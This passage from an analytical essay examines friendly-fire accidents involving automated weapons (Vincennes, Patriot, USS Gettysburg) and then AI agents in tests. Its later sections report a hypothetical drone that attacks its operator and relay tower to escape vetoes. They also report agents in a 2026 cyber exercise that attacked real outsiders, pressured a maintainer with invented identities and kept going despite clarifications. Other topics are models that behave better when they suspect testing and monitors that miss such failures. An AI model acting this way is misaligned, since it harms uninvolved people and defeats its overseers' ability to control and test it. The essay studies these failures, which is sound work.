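The inquiry attributed the crew's expectations to the mistaken F-14 identification, the intelligence warnings and the stress of the gun battle. It did not trace them to rehearsed scenarios, and it concluded that the crew was "adequately trained". The claim that drills caused the shooting therefore goes beyond the inquiry's findings.

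The training record does suggest a gap in the crew's preparation for identifying airliners. Before entering the Gulf, the crew had practised against terrorist aircraft, small boats and anti-ship missiles. In one exercise in May, 17 aircraft attacked the ship while ordinary air traffic flew nearby. The crew told them apart mainly by Mode 4, an encrypted IFF reply that only friendly forces can give. This method could not distinguish an Iranian fighter from an Iranian airliner, because neither would give that reply. Fogarty recommended that some target drones in future live missile exercises fly like airliners, which implies that crews had too little practice in deciding not to shoot.

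Practice of this kind might have taught the crew how weak most of its evidence was. The aircraft was flying towards the ship, but an airliner would have done the same, because the Vincennes was about a mile from the centre line of the airway to Dubai. The aircraft did not answer warnings on the military distress frequency, but a briefing for ships entering the Gulf had said commercial aircraft would not answer there. The pilot was probably too busy talking to air traffic controllers to listen to the civil distress frequency, and the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for. These signs were almost as likely from an airliner as from a fighter, so by Bayes's rule they should have changed the odds very little. A dive towards the ship would have been much stronger evidence, if it had happened.

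At least before the gun battle began, an aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas was also more likely to be an airliner than an F-14. Six airliners were due to leave that day, whereas F-14s had been flying one patrol a day. The identification supervisor checked the airline timetable, but Flight 655 was 27 minutes late.

American commanders disagreed about how much the false report of a dive mattered. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, wrote that the report "may have been pivotal". Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. All three defended Rogers's decision because of what his crew had told him and because he had less than four minutes to make it. The crew's errors also reached the public. According to the Los Angeles Times'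 *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe at first announced that the plane was diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its air corridor.

*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, cannot explain this accident, because the computer's data were right and the crew overrode them with their own reports. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, nevertheless places much of the blame on how the Navy acquired the system. It argues that designers of such systems heard from the crews too late to make changes, and that software can fail its users even if it meets every technical requirement. Crowe's comments partly support this. He wrote that Aegis had performed as designed, but he also asked for displays that would separate crucial data from the rest and show a captain whether an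 aircraft was climbing or descending.

### A Tornado that looked like a missile

In 2003 the Patriot crews made the opposite mistake by trusting a computer that was wrong. Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its computer classifies each radar track by how the object flies, whether it answers IFF, and other characteristics.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked with the Patriot missile system for more than 35 years. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only after an operator authorises the attack, which puts a human in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the human is on the loop. The operator can also abort a missile in flight, but has few other ways to influence what the computer does.

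The Army adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system that defended against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft fly that high, and the Army would have tolerated many mistakes in a nuclear war. Patriot operates lower, in busier airspace. Hawley calls its rules "brittle", meaning that they cope badly with unusual or ambiguous cases.

Late on 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars. The operators' screen showed a missile coming straight at them, and they had about a minute to decide whether to shoot it down. They fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

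The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found eight contributory factors. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The inquiry thought that the Army should have based them on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay with another battery and did not have a wider picture of nearby air traffic. The summary uses "autonomous" to mean that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the weapon was choosing targets by itself.

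The Tornado also failed to answer IFF queries. Ground crew had checked its encrypted Mode 4 before take-off, but the equipment had since developed a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit showed no warning. A crew unaware of the fault had no reason to follow the procedures for aircraft with broken IFF. The Patriot battery could query aircraft in Mode 4 but had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry thought the missing codes made the accident more likely, though Mode 1 would not have helped if the Tornado's whole IFF set had lost power.

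According to the summary, the Patriot crew launched the missile, which suggests that a person approved the attack. Human approval did little to protect the Tornado, because almost all the operators' information came from the computer. They could still have waited, and the inquiry found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had focused on recognising threats rather than false alarms.

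Recent events may have strengthened that trust. FlightGlobal, citing a report by US Central Command, says the battery had successfully engaged a real Iraqi missile the day before and was monitoring up to 50 tracks when it fired at the Tornado. The American report describes the operators as newly trained and the British summary describes them as fully trained, which could both be true.

### "Bring your launchers to ready"

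After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before Patriot fired. According to Hawley, batteries kept their computers in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. The computer could still select a target, but it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

Days later, electromagnetic interference created a false radar track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted the batteries to prepare, but because they were in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor turned on its seeker near the target's expected position, detected no ballistic missile, and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18. The Register (2004) names the pilot as Nathan White. He was returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk when the interceptor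 struck, killing him instantly.

The computer had made an identification error, but the director's order was a mode error. He acted as if the batteries would wait for another approval, and Hawley thinks he either didn't know they were in automatic mode or forgot. The accident resembles the one on the Saratoga, where officers who approved "arm and tune" did not realise that they were preparing live missiles. The standby rule did add a human decision, but it concerned only the state of the launchers, and nobody had to approve the target.

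An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thinks the board judged the director with hindsight. He doubts that the crew knew what they had hit, since they believed they were shooting at a ballistic missile.

### Eleven shots in 41,000 sorties

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and counted a third friendly-fire incident, in which an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that the battery had mistakenly tracked the aircraft first. This could have happened without carelessness on either side, because a radar tracking an aircraft looks like a threat to the pilot.

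The board found that Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly. Many training exercises had already exposed the problem, and the board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. It also found that air-defence systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone".

Its last criticism was that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not this war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one.

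Even a very low error rate is dangerous when friendly flights far outnumber enemy missiles. Patriot shot down friendly aircraft on two of 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000, but it engaged only 11 targets, so 18% of them were friendly. In a raid of 400 missiles with 400 friendly flights in the area, the same error rate per flight would produce an expected 0.02 friendly losses, and almost every target would be a real missile. The computer's identifications would therefore deserve much more trust in that raid, even though its accuracy would be the same.

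The board recommended fixing Mode 4, improving information sharing, and giving operators more control over the system's main actions. It also suggested safe corridors for returning aircraft. The head of RAF Strike Command, who reviewed the British inquiry, also recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. These measures would give crews evidence that doesn't depend on how Patriot's computer interprets a flight path.

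### Hawley's argument against routine drills

Giving operators more control helps only if they know when to overrule the computer. Hawley argues that Patriot training before the war did not teach this. It was too short, and crews counted as ready for duty once they could carry out set procedures correctly. The Army's board of inquiry criticised these "rote drills" for neglecting critical thinking. Hawley believes the drills made crews as brittle as the software. He concludes that an automated weapon supervised by an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

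Hawley wants trainees to face difficult cases in which the system may be wrong, so they learn from experience when to trust it. The Army has made some progress on this: it now accepts that Patriot can make mistakes and teaches crews to question the computer's classifications. But training had not become much longer by 2017, and soldiers still left the job before they were really proficient. Hawley reports that similar errors recur in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events depart from the test script.

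He set out the dangers in a 1992 working paper, and a senior technical specialist on the Army's investigation later told him that it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. That gives his argument some support, but two shootings are too few to establish how much training contributed, and a better-trained crew would still have lacked the Tornado's IFF reply and the view from headquarters. The crew had learned to fire early, so the strongest evidence for training as a cause is the British finding that a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado. In the F/A-18 case, the tactical director needed a reminder of which mode the batteries were in more than judgement about radar tracks.

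Hawley doubts that training is enough. After the shootings, an Army general asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people are very bad at watching an automatic system for long periods and then intervening correctly. He is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for such a job. Difficult exercises can teach a crew to recognise a doubtful track, but they cannot keep the crew alert through weeks when the computer is right.

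*Machine Failing* adds that poor equipment can make good operators fail. It quotes Hawley recalling an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded the panel anyway because it had already spent the money.

### The missiles that Patriot stopped

Defenders of automatic weapons can point to the rest of Patriot's record in Iraq. It engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The board called this "a substantial success", though it acknowledged that the Iraqi missiles were fairly slow and did not break up in flight as the Scuds of 1991 had.

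Failing to stop a real missile can kill far more people than the two friendly-fire shootings did. In 1991 a timing error in Patriot's software left it unable to stop a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. According to *Machine Failing*, engineers knew about the fault and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

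Hawley accepts much of this reply. He thinks defence against many missiles at once requires a high degree of automation, and that operators who trust the system too little can also be dangerous. After the F/A-18 shooting, the Air Force withdrew Patriot's authority to fire without specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley considers this impractical against ballistic missiles, which often arrive before anyone can ask permission. He thinks it was lucky that Iraq fired no more of them at targets Patriot was defending.

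The reply justifies automatic fire at ballistic missiles better than it justifies shooting down the Tornado. Patriot was not generally tasked with attacking aircraft in this war, and narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles would not have weakened its defence against ballistic missiles. The F/A-18 case is harder because the false track looked like a ballistic missile, which requires a fast response. Limiting automatic fire to ballistic missiles would not have saved White, though confirmation from a second radar might have, if it had come in time.

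### USS Gettysburg, 2024

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman and narrowly missed another. Houthi forces from Yemen were attacking the ships in the Red Sea. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the Gettysburg had mistaken the jet for a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile. The jet's crew did not know this as they watched the ship's missile change course towards them. They survived without serious injury.

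The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", to warn of possible friendly fire. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), commanders recognised the danger too late to use it. The Navy's investigation described a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

In a statement that Janes quotes, the Navy blamed a lack of opportunities for the Gettysburg to train with the rest of the carrier group and a lack of cohesion across the group. It also blamed a lack of "forceful backup", its term for crew members who speak up about a mistake and persist until someone deals with it. The Vincennes crew also needed more of this, since the officer who suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner got only a raised hand in reply.

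Investigators judged the Gettysburg's captain much more harshly than Fogarty had judged Rogers. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that they found the captain's decision to fire neither "reasonable" nor "prudent" given the information he had. Fogarty had concluded that Rogers "acted in a prudent manner" on the information available to him. That conclusion holds only if the available information is limited to what Rogers's crew told him, because the correct altitude was also available on a console beside him.

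## AI agents in simulated missions and tests, 2023 to 2026

Patriot's computer classified aircraft by rules that engineers had written. A system trained by machine learning develops its own ways of earning a high score or finishing a task, some of which surprise the people who set the task. Several stories since 2023 describe such systems acting against the wrong people in simulations and tests. None of these systems was a fielded weapon. One was imaginary, and the others were language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text) playing war games or attempting computer-security exercises.

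### The drone that attacked its operator

At a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described what sounded like a simulated test. As PolitiFact summarises his account, a drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human gave the final instruction. Training had reinforced destroying the sites as the preferred option, so the drone responded to "no-go" decisions by attacking the operator. After more training taught it not to attack the operator, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used.

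The story spread quickly online. According to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, the society added a notice to its website on 2 June saying that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. The War Zone reported that Hamilton also told the society the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, "real or simulated". But he maintained that the outcome was plausible, and said nobody would need to run the experiment to see that.

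An example with invented figures shows why he thought so. If the drone can destroy ten missile sites worth 10 points each and the operator vetoes four of them, the drone scores 60 by obeying and 100 by ignoring the vetoes. Ignoring them gains 40 points, so a penalty changes the choice only if it is above 40. A penalty of 30 still leaves the disobedient drone with 70 points, while a penalty of 50 leaves it with 50, which is less than it would score by obeying.

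The designers also have to penalise every other way of escaping the veto. If the drone loses 50 points for killing the operator but none for destroying the tower, it can destroy the tower and then all ten sites, and score 100 again. A better rule would award points only for sites the operator has approved. A drone that destroyed the tower at the start would then score nothing, because no approval could reach it.

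A drone that may fire unless a human vetoes the strike (a human on the loop) benefits from losing contact with its operator, but one that must wait for approval (a human in the loop) does not. Hamilton's drone supposedly needed a human's final instruction, but attacking the tower makes sense only if the drone could fire without one. Requiring approval doesn't remove every bad incentive, since the drone could still benefit from making a doubtful target look legitimate to the operator.

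The thought experiment shows that a careless scoring rule can reward a machine for disabling its supervisor, but not how often this would happen. A drone could learn to do this only if the programmers had made the operator and the tower destructible in the simulation and had let the drone keep scoring points after destroying them. It would also have to try the attack during training. The story does not involve a mode error, because the drone would have the same incentive in a simulation and in a war, and telling it which one it was in would make no difference.

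### Language models at war

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues tested five language models in a war game. Each model controlled eight imaginary countries and chose their actions, which ranged from diplomacy to nuclear attack. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models are long out of date, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

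Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) puts newer models into simulated nuclear crises. Payne complains that earlier writers had to theorise about how AI systems would reason under such pressure because they had no data on the systems' actual decisions. He also mentions experiments by Horowitz and others which suggest that a nuclear threat backed by an automated system may be more credible because it reduces human control. The fail-deadly computer in *WarGames* would have that advantage, but in the film it nearly starts a nuclear war.

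A war game can show how a model reasons about threats and which moves it prefers, but it is much weaker evidence of what the model would do with real missiles. A nuclear strike in a game is a legal move that kills nobody, so a model that launches one has not necessarily mistaken the game for reality. To find out whether a model decides differently in a game than in reality, researchers have to give it the same decision several times and vary only what it knows about whether the events are real. An accident in Britain in the summer of 2026 led to an experiment of that kind.

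### An exercise with a real internet connection

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how well AI agents could break into computer networks. An *agent* is a language model that works through a long task by itself, running programs and reading the results. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models, in which the agents attacked simulated networks to solve a security challenge.

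In ten of the runs, agents also acted against real people and organisations unconnected with the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5, a restricted Claude model from the American company Anthropic, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used invented identities to press its maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept, into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

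As in the Saratoga's drill, only part of the exercise was simulated. The target network was artificial, but the internet connection was real. AISI had left the connection open on purpose, partly so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the most the models could do. It had not told the agents to avoid using the internet in this way or deceiving people, because such instructions had seemed unnecessary for models with safety training.

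In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the intended task, which probably made it more likely to look elsewhere. But agents overstepped the limits in some runs with correct instructions too, so the faulty prompt is only part of the explanation.

Nobody approved the agents' actions individually or watched them in real time, ready to stop them. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. AISI noticed on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff then ended all the runs within an hour. Humans were effectively out of the loop for about three days, and the worst attack was stopped by its intended victim.

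### Did the model think it was a drill?

The charitable explanation is that Mythos 5 may have mistaken real people for part of an exercise, the reverse of M-5's mode error of mistaking an exercise for a battle. Its written reasoning partly supports this, since it called the people it was targeting "personas". But iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes a passage in which the model judged it more likely that GitHub, the website hosting the project, was "genuinely real". It apparently still treated the developers as part of the scenario.

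In August, AISI could not say to what extent the agent had believed it was in a fictional test. On 23 October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) and Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Both analyses examine the model's *alignment*, which AISI defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given.

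If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought the maintainer was simulated, it should attack less often once it learns that the maintainer is real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by replaying the incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the technical report behind the institute's post. An agent on a long task regularly summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added as many as 16 clarifications stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the internet was real.

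Mythos 5 resumed its task from the edited summary. A second program with no internet access made up realistic replies to its commands, so the replay could not hurt anyone. The researchers ran nine versions of the summary 25 times each, with the number of clarifications rising from 0 to 16 in steps of two.

The clarifications did not lower the attack rate. Even with all 16 in the summary, Mythos 5 continued in all 25 runs, although the researchers counted preparing a further attack as continuing, as well as carrying one out. But when they asked the model directly instead of letting it resume, about four clarifications were enough for it to answer, more than half the time, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

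The researchers then added a section ordering the model not to attack, but it continued in 3 of 25 runs (12%). With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Such a rate would be intolerable in a weapon, but the order worked far better than the 16 clarifications.

The model carried on despite clarifications that would correct both a mode error ("this is real") and an identification error ("that person is not a target"), so it is hard to argue that it simply thought it was in a drill. Unlike M-5, which lacked only a label, Mythos 5 would probably not have stopped if the maintainer had been labeled as real.

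The model's situation did not make the attack inevitable. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the incident. Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of its replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13% of theirs.

The replay was itself a simulation. If Mythos 5 noticed this, it was right to think that no real maintainer existed, despite what it had read in the summary. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay results because it recognised simulations too often. This problem seems less serious for Mythos 5. The researchers checked samples from a larger set of simulated tests, and in fewer than 10% of them the model wrote that the replies it received were fabricated. That rate is far too low to explain 25 attacks out of 25, although the model's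 written reasoning may not reveal everything that affects its behaviour.

In the experiment, the researchers either asked the model about harm or let it continue with its task, so its answers and its attacks came from separate runs. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* wrongly presents these as one sequence, in which the model agreed that an attack would be harmful and then proceeded. The evidence also does not establish that the model knew it was doing harm. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its safety training may carry over well to direct questions and badly to long, difficult tasks. In that case, the model could make the correct judgement but made little use of it when choosing its next action. Many of the attacking runs, for every model, contained no written reasoning about real-world harm.

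### Reasons that all pointed one way

When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often answered that the maintainer was simulated and gave bad reasons, of which Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which the model interpreted as bait planted by the designers of the exercise. But many human programmers use such assistants and keep such files, so finding one should barely have changed the estimated odds that the maintainer was real.

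The model's other reasons were odder. It sometimes treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the clock was fake, although the model was released in June of that year. It also treated agreement between websites about dates as a sign of a well-made simulation, although consistent sources are, if anything, evidence that the internet is real.

Every clearly invalid reason that the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which allowed the model to go on with its plan. Random confusion should produce some mistakes in each direction. The researchers call this pattern "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task. They suspect that training rewarded models for reaching convenient conclusions, but they had no access to the training data and describe their evidence as indirect.

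The Vincennes crew also fitted the facts to a conclusion when sailors reported a climbing airliner as a diving fighter. But they expected an attack and were afraid of it, so the truth would have been a relief, whereas for Mythos 5 it was an obstacle to finishing its task. Better displays would help a crew that has misread its instruments, but they are less useful for a system whose interpretation of the evidence depends on what it is trying to finish.

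### When the exercise label is false

Four incidents in Anthropic's own testing look more like ordinary mode errors, because the models had received false information. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Claude models were told in the prompt for security exercises built by an outside partner that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet, and they broke into the systems of real organisations.

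In July Anthropic attributed the attacks mainly to the models' belief that their targets were simulated. It withdrew this explanation in September, and wrote that it should not have relied only on what the models had said to make such strong claims about what they believed. The three incidents it had studied closely turned out to differ.

Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise allowed it to attack, and it hardly ever questioned that assumption. Its mistake was about which target the organisers meant. When Anthropic reran parts of the task with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked significantly less often.

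An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was a complete copy. When it later realised its mistake, it stopped attacking at once. In most of the reruns the same model kept attacking, so Anthropic thinks its good response in the original run may have been luck.

Mythos 5 went furthest. It published a malicious software package on a public site, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. In reruns, making it clearer that the internet was real had little effect on the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This was slightly more encouraging than the institute's replay, where 16 clarifications had no effect, but a false "simulation" label was still very hard to correct once given.

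Anthropic tested whether automated monitors would have caught the incidents. One kind reads a model's reasoning after the event for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to the same false conclusion, that everything was simulated. NORAD's officers avoided this mistake in 1979 by checking sensors that did not depend on the computer they doubted. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block an action while the model is working, caught the behaviour reliably.

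After the incidents, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million records of its models' work and found no other case as serious. Attacks like these were therefore rare in absolute terms. But most of those records did not come from an agent with an attack to carry out, an open connection and its safeguards switched off, which are the conditions that matter for judging how dangerous such exercises are.

### Why good behaviour in a test may not carry over

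*Evaluation awareness* is an AI model's recognition, or suspicion, that someone is testing it. Like organisers of military drills, testers try to hide that the situation is an exercise, but this is becoming difficult. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that an agent called OpenClaw, confined to an isolated test environment, had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was, despite measures to prevent this.

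Järviniemi and colleagues point out that a model's suspicions about a test can distort the results in opposite directions. The test exaggerates the danger if the model acts more recklessly than it would in real use because it thinks its surroundings are simulated, and understates it if the model suspects that its conduct is being tested and behaves better than usual.

The second distortion can be large. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model always behaves well when it suspects a test of its conduct. Then

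observed rate of misconduct = (1 − share of runs in which it suspects a test) × rate of misconduct when it does not

If the model misbehaves in 20% of runs where it does not suspect a test, and it suspects a test in 95% of test runs, the testers will see it misbehave in 0.05 × 20%, or 1%, of runs. If it suspects a test in only 5% of real tasks, it will misbehave in 0.95 × 20%, or 19%, of them. A model that never suspects a test and misbehaves 1% of the time would get the same test result, so the testers could not distinguish the two models from that result alone.

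The institute encountered this problem when it measured whether newer models had improved. It built 100 simulated security exercises and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. But Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer Claude models raised it much more often. The newer models may be safer or may be better at recognising the test, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently credit the drop to better alignment.

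GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs. But in 89% of runs it correctly wrote that the replies it was getting were fabricated, so it might try this less often against real people.

A model's statement that it is in a simulation, however, is not strong evidence that it is, so it is a poor reason to dismiss misconduct. Mythos 5 also wrote that its targets were simulated when they were real, and OpenAI has found models suspecting they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the work was genuine. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has said that nothing is real. The same reasoning does not apply to good behaviour from a model that suspects its conduct is being tested, so a bad result in these tests is more informative than a good one.

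Critics also complain that researchers contrive such tests until a model misbehaves. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes an earlier report in which AISI argued that much of this research relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. One example is a study in which Anthropic's researchers kept closing off a model's other options until it resorted to blackmail. Defenders answer that extreme scenarios show what a model can do, even if they do not show that it will do the same in ordinary use.

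The July incident is less open to this criticism, because nobody was trying to provoke an attack on outsiders, and the replay compared many runs that differed only in the clarifications. The evidence is still narrow, because it comes from security exercises in which the model was assigned to attack something, and Järviniemi and colleagues do not claim that it extends to other tasks. An armed drone would also have to attack some things and leave others alone, but no experiment here connected a language model to a weapon. The US directive on autonomous weapons calls for realistic testing, and the results would be harder to trust if a weapon's software could recognise a test.

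AISI has since concentrated on limiting what an agent can reach. It is adding finer controls on internet access, monitoring that can block an action during a run, and checks that agents can solve each task in the intended way. It now holds that containment should not depend on a model choosing to stay within its limits, a principle that would also have supported a lock on the Saratoga's launcher.

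## Whether a human supervisor catches the machine's error

People approved several of the mistaken attacks described so far, and in others a person who could have stopped the weapon did not know anything was wrong. Supporters of human control accept that a supervisor will miss some mistakes. They expect requiring approval to make mistaken attacks rarer, and a veto to keep one mistake from becoming many. Simple arithmetic helps test both claims, and several recent experiments provide evidence about the first.

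### Two failures instead of one

With a human in the loop, a mistaken attack needs two failures. The machine has to pick the wrong target, and the person has to accept it:

rate of wrong attacks = rate of machine errors × share of those errors that the person accepts

Suppose, with invented figures, that the machine errs in 1 of 100 attacks and the supervisor misses 1 in 10 of those errors. Then 1 attack in 1,000 is wrong, a tenth of the machine's error rate without supervision. If the supervisor misses 8 errors in 10, then 8 attacks in 1,000 are wrong, and the supervisor has stopped only a fifth of the errors.

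The two rates also affect each other. People trust a machine more if it has been reliable for a long time, if they have little to do themselves, or if other tasks keep them busy (Coco, 2023, *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*). Suppose engineers make the machine ten times more reliable, so that it errs in 1 of 1,000 attacks instead of 1 of 100, but the crew relaxes and misses 8 errors in 10 instead of 1 in 10. Wrong attacks then fall only from 10 to 8 in 10,000. Coco also cites experiments in which people with an automated aid did better than unaided people when the aid worked, but worse when it made an error.

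Human approval has worked best when the person knew something that the machine did not take into account. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, describes two such cases. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real first strike would involve far more than five and reported a malfunction. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. In April 1999 the crew of an American F-15E was steering a weapon towards a suspected Serbian radar when the picture from its nose camera showed what looked like a church steeple. Three seconds before impact, the weapons officer diverted the weapon to an empty field.

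The operator loses this advantage when the operator and the machine both have the wrong exercise status. Suppose a quarter of the machine's errors come from a wrong status, and the operator's screen shows the same wrong status. The operator still catches nine in ten of the other errors but none of these. The share of errors accepted rises from 10% to 32.5% (0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 10%), and the number of wrong attacks rises from 1 in 1,000 to more than 3 in 1,000. A second and a third approver relying on the same screen would not catch the status errors either.

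The person may also believe that a real attack is simulated, which can be just as dangerous. Approving the attack then seems correct because the drill appears to require it, as the Saratoga's officers assumed when they let their crew arm the missiles. Engineers call it a *common-mode failure* when one event disables several safeguards that seemed independent. Scharre's example is the Fukushima nuclear plant, which had backup generators in case it lost power and walls in case of flooding. In 2011 an earthquake cut the power and caused a tsunami that came over the walls and disabled 12 of the 13 generators.

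### Stopping a run of errors

Scharre's main argument is that a person in the loop who approves a wrong target may learn of the mistake and refuse the next one, while an autonomous weapon with the same fault can keep attacking until someone intervenes or it runs out of ammunition. Scharre calls the harm the weapon could do in that time its *damage potential*, which depends on how powerful it is, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel and how long people take to correct it.

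He compares weapons that could all use the same sensor to find enemy radars. The HARM, a missile that a pilot fires at a particular radar, flies for about four and a half minutes. The Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, so it has far more time to find a wrong target, but it can destroy only one. A reusable drone with several missiles could attack one wrong target after another.

Suppose such a drone carries eight missiles, attacks a new target every five minutes and begins to mistake friendly radars for hostile ones. Without a supervisor, it fires all eight missiles in 35 minutes. A supervisor who needs 12 minutes to notice the fault and stop the drone limits the damage to three targets. If an operator has to approve each attack and learns of the first mistake before the second request arrives, the drone hits only one.

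Every drone of that type would run the same software and therefore have the same fault. Scharre points out that thousands of people are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same mistake, so an autonomous weapon could fail less often than a human-controlled one and still carry a greater risk of catastrophe. But differences between people offer less protection if everyone receives the same false information, such as a wrong report about whether an exercise is under way.

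The argument also assumes that the operator finds out about the first mistake. The Patriot crew that shot down the F/A-18 apparently believed it had hit a ballistic missile. Scharre credits the operators with keeping the two Patriot shootings from becoming many more. People changed how the batteries operated after the Tornado was shot down, but the F/A-18 was shot down less than two weeks later.

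The case for putting a human on the loop instead is that the weapon doesn't have to wait for approval. If a ship detects a missile 6 kilometres away, the missile arrives in 20 seconds at 300 metres a second and in 6 seconds at 1,000 metres a second. If the crew needs eight seconds to recognise the missile and approve a shot, it has 12 seconds left to stop the slower one, but the faster one hits the ship two seconds before the crew decides.

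The weapon's speed also makes the veto less useful. A gun that fires 50 rounds a second, as the Yugiri's did, fires 100 rounds if its supervisor takes two seconds to react. That is probably enough to destroy a friendly aircraft, so the veto mainly protects any other aircraft the gun would fire on next. Scharre makes the same point about a self-driving car in dense motorway traffic, where giving an inattentive passenger a steering wheel creates "merely the illusion of control".

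However, human approval is sometimes possible even when warning times are short. The American C-RAM system defends bases against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds, which arrive quickly. It tracks them automatically and marks a no-fire sector around each friendly aircraft, but it does not fire until an operator has confirmed that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way. Because the system does almost all the work beforehand, the operator has only this narrow decision to make.

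### Identifying aircraft with an AI adviser

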